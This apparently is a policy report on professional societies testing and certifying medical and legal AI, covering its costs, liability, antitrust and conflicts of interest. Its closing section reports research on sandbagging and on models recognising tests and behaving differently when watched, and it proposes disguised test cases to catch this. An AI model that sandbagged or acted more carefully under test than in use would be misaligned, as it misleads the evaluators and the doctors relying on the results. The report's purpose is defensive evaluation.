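A general-purpose chatbot is a much worse fit. When a family doctor asks ChatGPT about a drug, usually no later document records the correct answer in a standard form. The doctor's prescription shows what the doctor decided, but not whether the chatbot was right or even whether the doctor followed its advice. A registry of harmful answers would be easier to build, but calculating an error rate would also require a count of the questions doctors had asked.

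### Who could give a certificate force

Congress made mammography accreditation compulsory. No similar law is close to passing for general-purpose AI, but a regulator, an accreditor or an insurer could still give a professional society's evaluations some force.

The FDA can formally recognise technical standards, and device makers can then cite them as part of their evidence. The FDA could recognise a society's test method in the same way. It hasn't yet decided how it will treat generative AI, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments on the agency's discussion paper. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the discussion paper would rank devices by how independently they act and how serious a wrong output would be. Under that approach, software that orders a drug by itself would need stronger evidence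 than software that suggests one to a doctor.

The AMA has also called for risk-based oversight. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing hospitals and other providers want the FDA to hold developers responsible for safety and performance, because they think developers are best placed to evaluate their own tools. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the agency to keep its current approach and avoid monitoring rules that ignore a product's actual risk.

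All this applies only to medical devices. The FDA will often have no authority over a general-purpose chatbot that its maker doesn't sell for diagnosis or treatment, even if thousands of doctors use it for both. A society's test would be most useful for such chatbots, though the FDA can give it the least support in these cases.

The registry might gain legal importance sooner. An AI company has petitioned the FDA to exempt some imaging software from review before sale, provided the software is monitored afterwards and the agency can audit that monitoring. The ACR has suggested Assess-AI as the independent monitor. If the FDA agreed, a society's registry would become part of the justification for keeping a product on the market.

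Hospital accreditors have a different kind of leverage. Accreditation by the Joint Commission, the largest accreditor in the United States, can help a hospital qualify for Medicare payments. In 2025, the commission issued guidance on responsible AI use with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and hospital group. If the commission made local testing a condition of accreditation, hospitals would have a strong reason to seek ARCH-AI recognition or something like it.

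Malpractice insurers could do the same through their prices. After the American Society of Anesthesiologists adopted standards for monitoring patients in 1986, some insurers offered discounts to anaesthetists who followed them. But those insurers knew from claims records how costly anaesthetic accidents were. Insurers today have far less experience of claims involving chatbots, so a discount for using certified AI would be largely guesswork for now.

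In law, a society's test could affect how much checking a lawyer has to do. Williams notes that the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 lets lawyers verify a tool's results less when earlier testing gives them a reasonable basis for relying on those results. But a certificate wouldn't excuse a false citation. Where a judge adopts New York's 2026 model rule, anyone who files a document prepared with AI must independently ensure that it contains no invented cases.

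### Who pays when a certified product causes harm

The AMA wants to move some of the legal risk away from doctors. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) describes a framework that gives physicians, developers and healthcare organisations separate responsibilities. The framework also targets indemnification clauses, which can make a customer cover a vendor's legal costs, according to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026).

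In November, the AMA called for federal and state laws to protect physicians when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. It also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data, according to Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*. Under its proposal, hospitals that require doctors to use a particular product would be responsible for any resulting harmful errors.

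The words "as intended" are a problem for general-purpose models. A chatbot's maker may never have stated a medical use, or may tell users not to rely on it for medical advice. A doctor who used it for a diagnosis might then get no protection. The entry for use in a society's certificate could help define proper use, but a court might still give more weight to the maker's terms. Bettelheim describes an Alabama case in which the developer of a tool that screened for heart abnormalities escaped liability because the tool's licence left final medical decisions to doctors.

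If doctors gain legal protection, injured patients will look for someone else to sue, and a society that certified the product is an obvious candidate. American courts have allowed such claims before. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a woman said she had slipped in shoes that carried the Good Housekeeping seal. A California appeals court let her sue Hearst, the magazine's publisher, for negligent misrepresentation, although Hearst had neither made nor sold the shoes.

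A case about blood banks is closer to a professional society's position. William Snyder contracted HIV from a transfusion in 1984. The American Association of Blood Banks, which set standards for blood banks and inspected them, had not recommended a test that might have detected the infected blood. A jury held the association 30% responsible, which came to $405,000 of the $1.35 million in damages, and New Jersey's Supreme Court upheld the verdict in 1996. The association was held liable for its standards, so a society that publishes guidance and leaves the testing to others doesn't avoid all legal risk.

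Certifying a company's procedures can also fail badly. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland approved the quality system of PIP, a French breast implant maker that was secretly using industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland argued that its job had not included testing the implants. After years of conflicting rulings, a Paris appeals court found in 2021 that the certifier had been negligent.

Even under these cases, a patient harmed by a certified product's mistake would normally have to show that the society was careless and that its carelessness contributed to the injury. A narrow certificate helps protect the society, because the college never vouched for product B's advice about children. Good records and quick action on complaints also help. The society's greatest legal risk probably comes from leaving its mark on a product after learning of a dangerous fault.

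### How a standards committee can break antitrust law

A certificate can also harm the companies that don't get one. *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) concerned a safety device that shuts off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for these devices. Hydrolevel, a rival, had developed a version with a time delay and won an important customer.

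A vice president of McDonnell & Miller was also vice chairman of the society's subcommittee on heating boilers. Company officials met the subcommittee's chairman and planned a letter asking whether a device with a time delay would satisfy the boiler code. The chairman helped draft the reply, which went out on the society's letterhead and implied that such devices were unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's sales staff then used the reply to discourage customers from buying Hydrolevel's product.

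The society's leaders hadn't known about the plan, and the society gained nothing from it. The Supreme Court still held the society liable, six to three, because the volunteers had acted with its apparent authority. The trial jury had set damages at $3.3 million, which antitrust law triples, but an appeals court ordered a recalculation.

A bar association could easily repeat the pattern. Its AI committee would need people who understand legal research products, many of whom work for the companies that sell them. If one of them helped write an official answer stating that ChatGPT didn't meet the association's standard, OpenAI could cite *Hydrolevel* against the association. The association should keep vendors' employees out of decisions about their employers' products or competing ones, and have someone outside the committee check every official interpretation before it goes out.

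The test also has to be fair. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a maker of gas heaters alleged that the American Gas Association had denied its heaters a seal of approval without using objective tests, and that gas companies then refused to supply gas for them. The Supreme Court let the case go ahead. A society faces less legal risk if it publishes its criteria, applies them to every product, hears appeals and leaves members free to use products that failed.

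Under a 2004 law, standards bodies that follow open procedures and notify the government in advance can generally limit their liability to actual damages instead of triple damages. Even so, a small society that wrongly failed a major AI product could face a claim larger than its annual budget.

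## Staff, money and independence

Even if nobody sues, testing AI can cost more than a small society has. Most of the money pays for experts' time.

### What one evaluation costs

Suppose a medical society tests one product on 1,000 cases, and three doctors each spend ten minutes marking every answer. That would take 500 hours and produce 3,000 ratings, slightly more than radiologists gave to chest X-ray reports at the ACR's 2025 meeting. Those reports were probably quicker to judge, since at ten minutes a rating the average radiologist there would have spent more than four hours marking.

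If the society covers four products and each gets three major updates a year, it has to run 12 tests a year. Marking them takes 6,000 hours, a full year's work for three doctors.

Public figures for what experts charge per hour to mark AI answers are hard to find, so the rate here is an estimate. A doctor who earns $300,000 for 2,000 hours of work makes $150 an hour. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) reports that professionals who train and evaluate AI earn on average 15–25% more per hour than in their main jobs, which suggests a rate of about $180. For comparison, the ACR paid its vice president for data science $331,000 in the 2023 filing year, according to Lucidodata's *American College of Radiology*, or about $165 an hour.

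The table compares two ways of running the 12 tests. It assumes that each case takes two hours of experts' time to write, that one engineer costs $250,000 a year including overheads, and that each answer costs $1 to generate and another $1 for a model judge to mark. In the cheaper version, three doctors check a random 10% of the answers. They also mark 300 answers beforehand to test the judge, and read the 5% of answers that it flags as dangerous.

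| First-year cost | Doctors mark everything | Model judge with a 10% audit |
|---|---|---|
| Marking or auditing 12 tests | $1,080,000 (6,000 hours) | $108,000 (600 hours) |
| Testing the judge and reading flagged answers | None | $75,600 (420 hours) |
| Writing 1,000 cases | $360,000 (2,000 hours) | $360,000 (2,000 hours) |
| Evaluation engineer | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| Computing | $12,000 | $24,000 |
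| Total | $1,702,000 | $817,600 |

The judge saves 83% of the marking hours but only about half the total cost, because somebody still has to write the cases and run the software. If the society replaces a fifth of its cases each year, the totals in later years fall to about $1.4 million without the judge and $530,000 with it. The cheaper version is worth having only if the judge catches dangerous answers, and the judges in the VERA-MH study missed about one in five of them.

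### What societies have to spend

The ACR could afford either version. Association Insight's *American College of Radiology* lists revenue of $136.8 million and expenses of $130.0 million for the 2023 tax year, so the more expensive version would increase the ACR's spending by about 1.3%. The ACR has 490 staff and, according to its *Impact Report 2025* (2025), more than 2,000 member volunteers.

But its AI work brings in very little of that revenue. The ACR earned $70.9 million from quality and safety, the heading under which it reports on accreditation, and $76,751 from data science and informatics. It has to pay for AI evaluation from its other income or find a donor. According to Granted AI, the Moore Foundation gave it $1.3 million in 2023 to develop a framework for managing AI throughout its use. The AI programmes are still small. In 2025, ARCH-AI covered 29 organisations and Assess-AI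 24 facilities, while the ACR's accreditation served more than 38,000 entities.

The American Roentgen Ray Society, another radiology body, spent $9.47 million in 2024, according to ProPublica's *American Roentgen Ray Society*. The cheaper version would cost nearly 9% of that, so the society would probably have to cut other spending.

The smallest specialty societies cannot afford to evaluate AI models. The American College of Nuclear Medicine had an operating budget of $119,400 in its 2025 filing, and one foundation supplied $132,400 of its $144,300 revenue, according to a summary that ChatGPT wrote for Impala's *American College of Nuclear Medicine*. Testing one product on 299 cases would cost about $135,000 for the experts' time alone.

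Volunteers could replace much of the paid marking. Doctors have to keep earning education credits, usually at one per hour, and the ACR awarded 227,120 in 2025. If the bodies that oversee medical education accepted marking as education, the 6,000 hours of marking would add less than 3% to that number. But volunteers can't easily replace the engineer, because a committee that meets four times a year won't rerun 1,000 cases in the week that OpenAI changes ChatGPT, and few societies seem to employ anyone who could.

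### Countries with fewer resources

*On the missing benchmarks layer and a potential solution* (Daniel, Ibañez and colleagues, 2026) describes a wider version of this problem in Latin America, where public institutions buy AI systems that companies built elsewhere, with almost no tests of how they perform locally. In one of its examples, software for identifying crop pests that was trained on North American and European photographs may confidently misidentify an insect on a Colombian coffee farm, and without a local test nobody would notice.

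Daniel and colleagues argue that writing a benchmark takes four kinds of expertise. To test whether a model can identify diseases and drugs in Mexican health records, a clinician has to decide what counts as correct, a machine learning engineer has to turn those decisions into a scoring method, a statistician has to choose a representative set of records, and a software developer has to make the test run reliably. Clinicians who lack the other three skills can't contribute, which they call the main limit on how many regional benchmarks exist.

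The four authors conclude that extra money for the technical side won't help as long as clinicians are excluded, and that the region needs software that lets experts write tests themselves. This underrates the obvious alternative of having four people write the tests together. A Mexican medical college doesn't need a doctor who can program if it can borrow an engineer and a statistician from a university. Three of the authors work at SURUS, the organisation behind the proposal, so they have some stake in a technical solution.

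Their proposed platform, LatamBoard, would at least spare each college from building its own software. Universities, companies and professional groups would publish benchmarks there, sorted by task, field and language variety, with separate entries for tests in Chilean and Colombian Spanish, for example. Anyone could rerun a test on a new model. However, publishing the tests openly makes contamination more likely, and Daniel and colleagues leave open who would maintain the tests and pay for the computing. They also say that a health benchmark needs the profession's authority to influence what hospitals buy, and that the Latin American institutions that could provide it haven't yet organised to do so.

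### Competing with AI companies for experts

Societies also have to compete for markers and question writers with AI companies and their data suppliers, which pay doctors, lawyers and engineers to write test questions and training tasks. One of those suppliers, micro1, gave Esposito and Zhang records of more than 1,000 professionals in law, medicine, engineering and finance.

The premium averaged 15–25% but varied widely. The quarter of workers with the hardest tasks and scarcest credentials, whom a society would most want on its panel, earned 35–50% more than in their main jobs, while those on routine tasks earned almost nothing extra. For the doctor on $150 an hour, the harder work would pay about $200 to $225. In medicine, the highest premiums went to work on unusual cases with several kinds of evidence, and in law to questions of statutory interpretation and new points of precedent.

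Esposito and Zhang use the figures to support a general argument that benchmark questions get more expensive to replace as AI improves. A question helps to rank two models only if one gets it right and the other gets it wrong. As models improve, they all get the easy questions right, so only the hardest ones still separate them. Few specialists can write such questions, and training more of them is slow.

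In one mathematical model, a test score is the sum of the AI's true quality, a bias from causes such as contamination, and random noise divided by the test's validity. If validity falls by half, the noise doubles, and a lead that once showed a real difference in quality may now be due to chance. Private companies will spend too little on restoring validity, because they pay the full cost while hospitals, regulators and competitors share the benefit.

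The wage figures support this only in part. Freelancers usually pay for their own health insurance and holidays, so a premium of 15–25% may only replace what an employer would have provided. People whose main jobs pay better than micro1 are also unlikely to be in the data. And micro1 sells expert labour, so it gains if customers believe such labour is scarce. The difference between hard and easy tasks is better evidence, because freelance costs wouldn't explain it. After allowing for field, credentials and experience, workers on the hardest quarter of tasks earned a premium about 28 percentage points higher than those on the easiest quarter.

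A society may also need fewer star specialists than the argument implies, because it isn't mainly trying to rank the best models. If every leading product gives the right painkiller dose for a child, Esposito and Zhang would consider that question no longer informative. It is still essential to a college of family doctors, because the next version might get it wrong. Any competent family doctor can write and mark such a question. The scarce experts matter more when a society wants to know which of two good products handles a rare disease better.

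Professional societies in poorer countries may face the toughest competition for staff. Esposito and Zhang found that pay for routine evaluation work converges on one global rate. A rate that seems ordinary to an American lawyer could be several times what a Bolivian lawyer earns, and a Bolivian bar association would struggle to match it.

### Why information about legal AI is scarce

In law, the shortage of public test results has already caused trouble. More than 1,700 legal cases have involved facts, cases or laws that AI made up, according to Stanford HAI. In July 2026, Guha, Zhang and colleagues explained the shortage in *There is no free benchmark*, published in the journal PNAS. They call legal AI "illegible", meaning that there is little public information about how well the products in use perform. A detailed explanation of how a vendor built its product wouldn't make the product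 more legible, because it wouldn't give an error rate.

Legal answers are expensive to mark because lawyers have to read them. Those lawyers may reasonably disagree, since a brief that persuades one judge can fail with another. Unlike the correct reading of an X-ray, the right answer to a question about eviction can also differ between neighbouring counties. The legal profession tends to record effort, such as hours worked, rather than outcomes. Regulators have concentrated on how lawyers use AI, so hardly any rules require vendors to disclose test results.

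The team submitted the paper in May 2025, and some of it is now out of date. It says that no public benchmarks cover contract changes or legal research questions and that markers have to check answers by hand. Vals AI's tests now cover both kinds of work, and an AI model has done some of the marking, but outsiders can't check most of the questions.

A published benchmark can also mislead. Guha and colleagues divide its design into six choices: the task, the cases, how the test is run, the measurements, the products included, and how much to publish. A company can make any of these choices in a way that favors its own product. Paxton AI advertised accuracy above 94% on what it called a Stanford hallucination benchmark, but the test only covered whether one case had explicitly overruled another, and simple word-counting programs get nearly all of those questions right. Google once reported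 that Gemini, prompted in an unusual way, had beaten GPT-4 on a general knowledge test. When others tested both models in the same way, GPT-4 scored higher.

The choice of products can distort a ranking too. Chatbot Arena, which ranks chatbots by users' votes, let a few favoured companies test many versions in private and publish only the best. An overall score can also hide danger even when nobody intends it. One X-ray model for detecting collapsed lungs scored 0.87 overall, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored only 0.77 for patients without a chest drain, whose collapsed lungs had not yet been treated.

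Nobody in the legal market is well placed to make all six choices. Vendors have money and engineers but want to sell their products. Law firms know how lawyers use the products, but a firm that finds the best one gains an advantage by keeping quiet. Academics know how to test rigorously, but they often can't get the products and get little credit for repeating a study on a new version. Courts, bar associations and government agencies have a duty to the public but lack technical staff.

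Guha and colleagues therefore match the method to the money available. Each level in the table has roughly a tenth of the resources of the level above it.

| Resources | Suggested method | Precedent | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | One independent body writes private tests and repeats them, for example every year | Face recognition tests by NIST, the US standards agency, since 1994 | Few bodies have both the money and the staff |
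| Medium | A consortium divides the work among regulators, academics, law firms and vendors | MLPerf, which has compared AI hardware since 2018 | Large firms may steer the test and delay publication |
| Low | Small grants pay researchers for one narrow test | Academic research grants | Most products go untested |

### Where a professional society fits

The paper groups bar associations with courts and government agencies, and predicts that such bodies will struggle to judge the quality of legal work. That seems too pessimistic about bar associations, which lack engineering expertise but can draw on lawyers to judge the work. Bar examiners mark thousands of essays a year, and the Nevada bar found lawyers willing to score five products.

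A society also resembles the law firms in this analysis because its members buy the products. It can ask members what they use AI for, but the largest firms or hospitals may want it to test expensive products that only they can afford. Guha and colleagues warn that consumers of legal AI could split into "rich" and "poor" consortia, with better tests for those who already have the most advice.

Beyond that, a society's options depend on its budget. The ACR could run its own programme at the high level, at least for radiology. A large bar association could organise a consortium, and Guha and colleagues suggest giving continuing education credit to lawyers who help. A small bar association would do better to pay a university for a single test. They recommend that it test tools people use when they can't afford a lawyer, for example by checking ChatGPT's answers about bankruptcy, housing or child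 custody. This is a good use of a small budget because these users can't check the answers themselves. But the test might show that people don't need to hire lawyers, and the association would have paid for it with its members' fees.

### Members who may lose work

The same conflict became public in medicine in autumn 2026. On 29 September, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, told a summit in Washington that AI could offer a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country." Felipe Millon, an OpenAI executive, told the same audience that failing to get a second opinion from AI was already malpractice. *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed* (Littrell, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had helped sponsor the event.

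Six physician groups replied the next day. The American College of Physicians' *Statement from leading physician organizations on the role of augmented intelligence* (2026) lists them as the AMA and the national bodies for family doctors, paediatricians, obstetricians, internists and surgeons. They wrote that such claims "diminish physician expertise and risk undermining patients' trust." They based their case on doctors' training, judgement and responsibility rather than test results. They also welcomed AI as a tool and asked for care in developing it.

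Kennedy argued more specifically that a patient's record can run to a thousand pages, which AI can read but a doctor with six minutes can't. A society could test this, though the result might embarrass either side. It could hide an old drug reaction in each of 100 long records, give doctors six minutes with each record, and count how often the doctors, the AI, and doctors using the AI found it.

On 17 August, former White House health adviser Ezekiel Emanuel, venture capitalist Vinod Khosla and two co-authors published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* in JAMA. They argue that AI already equals or beats doctors at five tasks: gathering information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment and managing chronic disease. They expect the gap to widen as AI improves and doctors lose skills by relying on it. They also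 argue that once AI is consistently better, doctors who supervise it will tend to make care worse by overruling correct answers. Owens (2026) reports in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* that they expect autonomous AI to be ready for some of this work by 2030.

Littrell reports that John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, told Wired that some of the studies behind the paper were simulations, not blinded experiments. This is a fair objection, and better studies could settle it. Whyte also told Owens that performing a diagnostic test is not the whole practice of medicine. That is true, but it doesn't answer the claim. A patient with chest pain would want to know whether a doctor or an AI model is more often right about the cause, whatever else the doctor does well.

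Robert Wachter, a physician whose book the JAMA paper criticises, takes a middle position in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026). He agrees that AI will learn to make sense of messy real cases, but thinks the JAMA paper gives too little weight to what doctors do beyond diagnosis and choosing treatment.

Everyone in this argument has something to gain. Millon's employer sells AI, and Khosla's firm was an early investor in OpenAI. Part of the job of doctors' organisations is to defend doctors' work. The ACR says that in 2025 it stopped bills in 21 states that would have let other health workers do more of radiologists' work, and its sister association awarded $95,000 for campaigns against such bills. *RFK Jr.'s AI claims spark physician backlash* (Landi, 2026) reports that McKinsey, a consulting firm, claims AI can already perform 16–22% of American outpatient care. A society whose members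 earn their living from that care may not want to find out whether the claim is true.

None of this proves that a society would falsify a result, but it could bias an evaluation for or against AI without doing so. In the earlier example, Product A did much better alone than doctors did with it, and a society could hide that by never testing the product alone. It could also set a low pass mark, because many of its members already use AI and would like official support for doing so.

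### Money from vendors

The best-known warning about vendors concerns the AMA. In August 1997, it agreed to let Sunbeam, an appliance maker, put the AMA's name on products such as blood pressure monitors, thermometers and heating pads. The deal was exclusive for five years. The AMA would earn royalties on sales but had no plans to test the products.

Doctors and consumer groups objected to the AMA's deal with Sunbeam, and the AMA tried to withdraw within weeks. Sunbeam sued, and in 1998 the AMA paid $9.9 million to settle. Several of its senior executives lost their jobs. Even if Sunbeam's thermometers were good, the deal would have misled shoppers, who would have taken the AMA's name as a medical judgement when Sunbeam had only licensed it.

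An AI company could influence a society in subtler ways, such as by sponsoring its annual meeting, renting an exhibition stand, or lending free accounts and engineers for a test. Suppose AI vendors provide $1 million of a society's $10 million income. If the society fails one vendor's product and that vendor withdraws its $200,000, the society might have to cut one or two staff. The vendor may never need to make a threat, because the society's managers can work out the likely loss themselves.

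Partnerships also affect who tells the public about a result. Harrison.ai, not the ACR, announced how its model did in the 2025 exercise. The company deserves some credit for publishing an unflattering comparison, but a vendor with a worse score would have had less reason to publish. Medical societies need AI companies to provide access to products and correct technical mistakes, but they can refuse royalties, publish every payment, and keep staff who raise money from vendors away from the evaluation.

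### Protecting the result

The cheapest safeguard is a protocol that the society publishes before it starts testing. It should name the products, the number of cases, the groups to compare, the pass mark and the publication date. If the protocol includes a test of the AI working alone, the society can't quietly drop that result later. Magesh and colleagues registered their plan before they tested legal research products. But a protocol doesn't stop a society from choosing a convenient question. Radiologists, for example, could commit to testing only the rare scans on which they expect to beat the software.

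Blind marking prevents markers from deliberately favouring their colleagues, but only if they can't tell whether a doctor or a chatbot wrote an answer. AI answers often have a recognisable length and style, so the society should ask every marker to guess the source of each answer, and should publish how often they were right. In a test with equal numbers of each, the blinding worked if markers guess correctly about half the time, but readers should be suspicious of the comparison if they are right 80% of the time.

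Patients and clients can help with decisions that don't require professional knowledge. A patient may not know the right dose of a blood thinner, but can judge whether faster advice is worth one serious bleed per 1,000 answers. Patients might also choose some of the test tasks, which would make it harder for doctors to test only what doctors do well. But one patient on a committee of 12 can easily be outvoted, and may come to see things as the doctors do. Several paid members with the right to publish a dissent would have more influence.

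Esposito and Zhang recommend hiding the live questions but publishing nearly everything else, so a sceptical doctor can still see who set the pass mark. The published details would include who governs the test, how they choose markers and check for contamination, and when they retire old questions.

Pooling money would let small societies afford evaluation. Suppose three radiology bodies share a centre with four staff, which costs $1 million a year, and each pays in proportion to its revenue. The ACR would pay about $925,000, the American Roentgen Ray Society about $74,000, and the American College of Nuclear Medicine just under $1,000. But the ACR could expect to choose most of the tests, because it would supply more than 90% of the money. Guaranteeing every society a share of the test cases would protect the smaller ones, as long as the ACR still thought the centre was worth paying for.

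A centre could also serve several professions, because the software that sends cases to a model, stores the answers and runs the judge works in much the same way whether the case involves a prescription, a contract or a beam. The societies could share the centre's engineers and statisticians, while each wrote its own cases and decided what counted as dangerous. Vendors might pay a flat fee per product before testing, whatever the result. They could still refuse to pay the following year, so the centre would need enough savings to run for a year without their fees.

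The AMA's Center for Digital Health and AI could host evaluations in medicine. The AMA launched it in October 2025 to develop standards for clinical decision tools with specialty societies, regulators and AI developers, according to JUCM's *AMA Doubles Down on Limits For Artificial Intelligence*. AMA policy also calls on specialty societies to use their expertise to ensure that AI is clinically validated. But the AMA has publicly insisted that AI can't replace doctors, so critics would dismiss any result from its own centre that supported that position. A finding that doctors outperformed a chatbot would be more convincing from a separate board on which doctors held fewer than half the votes.

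## How society tests could connect to general AI safety evaluation

Governments, nonprofits and AI companies already test ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for dangers that aren't specific to one profession. Some of their findings affect how much a professional society can rely on its own results. For example, a medical society's score for a model's drug-dosing advice is much less useful if the model gives more cautious answers in tests than in everyday clinical use.

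### What the general evaluators measure

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for RAND, lists the main bodies outside the AI companies that test AI, including METR, Apollo Research, Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI has apparently changed its name since. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

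| Evaluator | Main questions |
|---|---|
| AI Security Institute (UK) | Can a model help someone make a biological weapon or break into a network? How easily can users get round its safeguards? |
| CAISI (US) | Similar national security questions, and how Chinese models compare with American ones |
| METR | How long a task can an AI agent finish alone? Could it escape its developer's control? |
| Apollo Research | Does a model deceive people or pursue hidden aims, and does it notice when someone is testing it? |
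| AI companies | Does a new model cross the danger thresholds in the company's own safety policy? |

The companies also do some domain evaluation, such as OpenAI's HealthBench. But most safety evaluation focuses on catastrophes, as do the laws behind it. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that state laws on advanced AI define catastrophic risk by the harm from a single incident. California's threshold is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. If a chatbot's wrong dosing advice poisoned 60 children in separate incidents over a year, the harm wouldn't meet that threshold.

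### The harms that fall between

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, studied a different kind of testing, which covers AI's effects on society. They read 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources, mostly from outsiders. They scored each one from 0 to 3 for how much it disclosed about seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance between groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. A score of 1 means a vague mention, and 2 means a concrete result with little explanation.

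None of the seven is about whether professional advice is correct. Reuel and colleagues left out tests of models in particular applications, which they say need knowledge of the setting that developers often lack. They also left out joint reports with the AI Security Institute, METR and Apollo Research, because those deal with subjects such as biosecurity. The mapping therefore can't be used to count the missing medical or legal tests. It does show that checking for a wrong dose falls under neither of the two main kinds of testing.

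| Harm in professional work | Nearest of the seven subjects | What a test on that subject would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| A toddler gets an adult's dose, or a lawyer gets the wrong appeal deadline | None | The whole problem |
| Advice is worse for patients who write poor English | Unequal performance | Whether the difference is big enough to injure anyone |
| One client's secret turns up in another client's contract | Privacy | Leaks between a firm's own files, since the usual tests look for personal data from training |
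| A chatbot reassures a suicidal user who needs urgent help | Sensitive content | Whether a clinician would find the reply safe |

Developers' reports give little detail even on subjects that fit a society's concerns. Google's reports averaged 1.33 on unequal performance, OpenAI's 1.18 and Anthropic's 0.67. A medical society that wanted to know whether ChatGPT served some patients worse than others would rarely have found a usable figure in them. Outsiders' evaluations averaged 2.64 across all subjects and developers' averaged 0.77, but the comparison favors outsiders because of how Reuel and colleagues found their studies. They searched for evaluations of each subject, so nearly every outside study they found had something to report, while developers scored zero on subjects they didn't report on. The scores also measure detail rather than quality, and the search ended in October 2025.

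One company interviewee said that evaluations often happen only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us." A professional society can't regulate developers, but it can affect adoption. If a college of family doctors published models' dosing scores and its members used them to choose products, developers would have a commercial reason to test dosing themselves.

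Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, found a related gap in academic work. They collected 791 measures of AI's ethical qualities from 257 computing papers, nearly all published before the autumn of 2023. About 57% of the measures assess the model and 43% assess its output, but only 25% assess the interaction between the output and the user (some measures fall into more than one category). Many also come with no guidance on what score should lead someone to change or withdraw the system.

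### What societies could supply

Medicine already has thresholds and severity scales for many kinds of error. American hospitals often grade medication errors from A to I on an index from a national council that includes doctors' and pharmacists' bodies. A category B error never reached the patient, a D error reached the patient and required monitoring, an F error caused temporary harm and a hospital stay, and an I error contributed to a death. A safety evaluator that only counted medical errors would treat a forgotten reminder to take a pill with food the same as a tenfold overdose. A scale like this, adapted to grade likely harm, would let the evaluator count the two separately.

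Societies could also supply tasks. METR rates AI agents by how long the tasks they can complete take a skilled person, and most of those tasks involve software. If a professional college timed 50 family doctors on the same medication reviews, METR could put some medical work on that scale. Sarma and colleagues want evaluators to keep secret test sets under strict access controls, as examination boards have done for decades.

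Qualified graders matter most when a bad answer looks good. Safety evaluators worry about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. A sandbagged answer about chemotherapy might be fluent and cautious but slightly out of date, which only an oncologist would notice.

Incident reports would show evaluators what goes wrong in real use. British structural engineers have a confidential scheme, CROSS, through which anyone can report a safety concern about a building. A similar scheme for AI would need to record the product and version, the question, the answer, what the professional did next, and any harm. Suppose doctors, lawyers and engineers each report a few cases in which a chatbot copied a wrong figure from an attached document. No single society would see much of a pattern, but a general evaluator that received all the reports could test for the weakness.

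### What societies need in return

Besides access to models, a society needs software to run its tests and a secure computer system to hold patient records and secret questions. The AI Security Institute offers its evaluation software, Inspect, for free, which would save a society much of the programming. A secure system is harder to share, but a small society would do better to borrow one than to build its own.

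Societies could also borrow methods of elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability with better instructions, worked examples, tools and repeated attempts. Safety evaluators testing for weapons knowledge want to find the best answer a determined criminal could get, while a medical society mostly wants to know what answer a hurried doctor gets from one badly typed sentence. Knowing both would still help the society. If a model gives the right dose 80% of the time with ordinary instructions and 97% with better ones, the developer can fix much of the problem without a new model, and the society can tell members what to type in the meantime.

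A society working alone will find it hardest to determine whether a model behaves the same in use as in a test. In 2025, researchers led by Joe Needham showed models transcripts from both tests and real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Anthropic reported the same year that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes generated statements that it thought it was in a test, and that it misbehaved somewhat more when researchers suppressed its internal signs of that recognition. Both models are old, and newer ones are unlikely to be worse at recognizing a test.

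If a chatbot gives safer answers in a society's test than in ordinary use, the cause is more likely to be the neat, exam-style wording of the questions than any intent to deceive. The college could disguise some cases as ordinary queries, with members' abbreviations and typing errors. If 2% of answers in ordinary use were dangerous, 100 disguised cases would have an 87% chance of revealing at least one. An evaluator with inside access could also read the model's reasoning on the undisguised cases for signs that it had recognised them as tests.

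### A dosing claim in two layers

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Nuclear plants and railways have long had them. In England, NHS standards require the makers of health software and the organisations that install it to each write one.

At least four pieces of evidence are needed to support the claim that, when a family doctor asks a certain chatbot for a child's dose, fewer than one answer in 100 is dangerously wrong.

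| What has to be true | Evidence | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| The doses are right | 299 realistic cases with no dangerous answer | The college |
| The model is as careful in use as in tests | Disguised cases, and checks of the model's reasoning | A general evaluator, using the college's cases |
| The answer survives bad information and pressure | Tests with wrong figures in documents, and with users who insist they are right | A general evaluator for the model's error rate, the college for how often this happens to doctors |
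| Doctors get the version that was in the test | Dated records of every change | The developer |

Suppose the college has only the first. Its 299 clean cases put the rate of dangerous answers just under 1%, so the claim seems to hold. But a general evaluator has found that when a document contains a wrong figure, this model repeats it 30% of the time. The college's incident reports and a sample of members' queries suggest that 4% of dosing questions include a pasted record with a wrong weight or dose. The chatbot would repeat a wrong figure in 1.2% of answers (0.04 × 0.30). If half of those were dangerous, that alone would make 0.6% of answers dangerous.

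The other 96% of questions could add as much as 0.96%, for a total of nearly 1.6%, so the evidence no longer supports the claim. To support it, the college would have to show a rate of about 0.42% or less on clean questions, which takes about 720 cases with no dangerous answer instead of 299. The developer could also train the model to question figures that look wrong. The college needed both the 30% and the 4% to find the problem.

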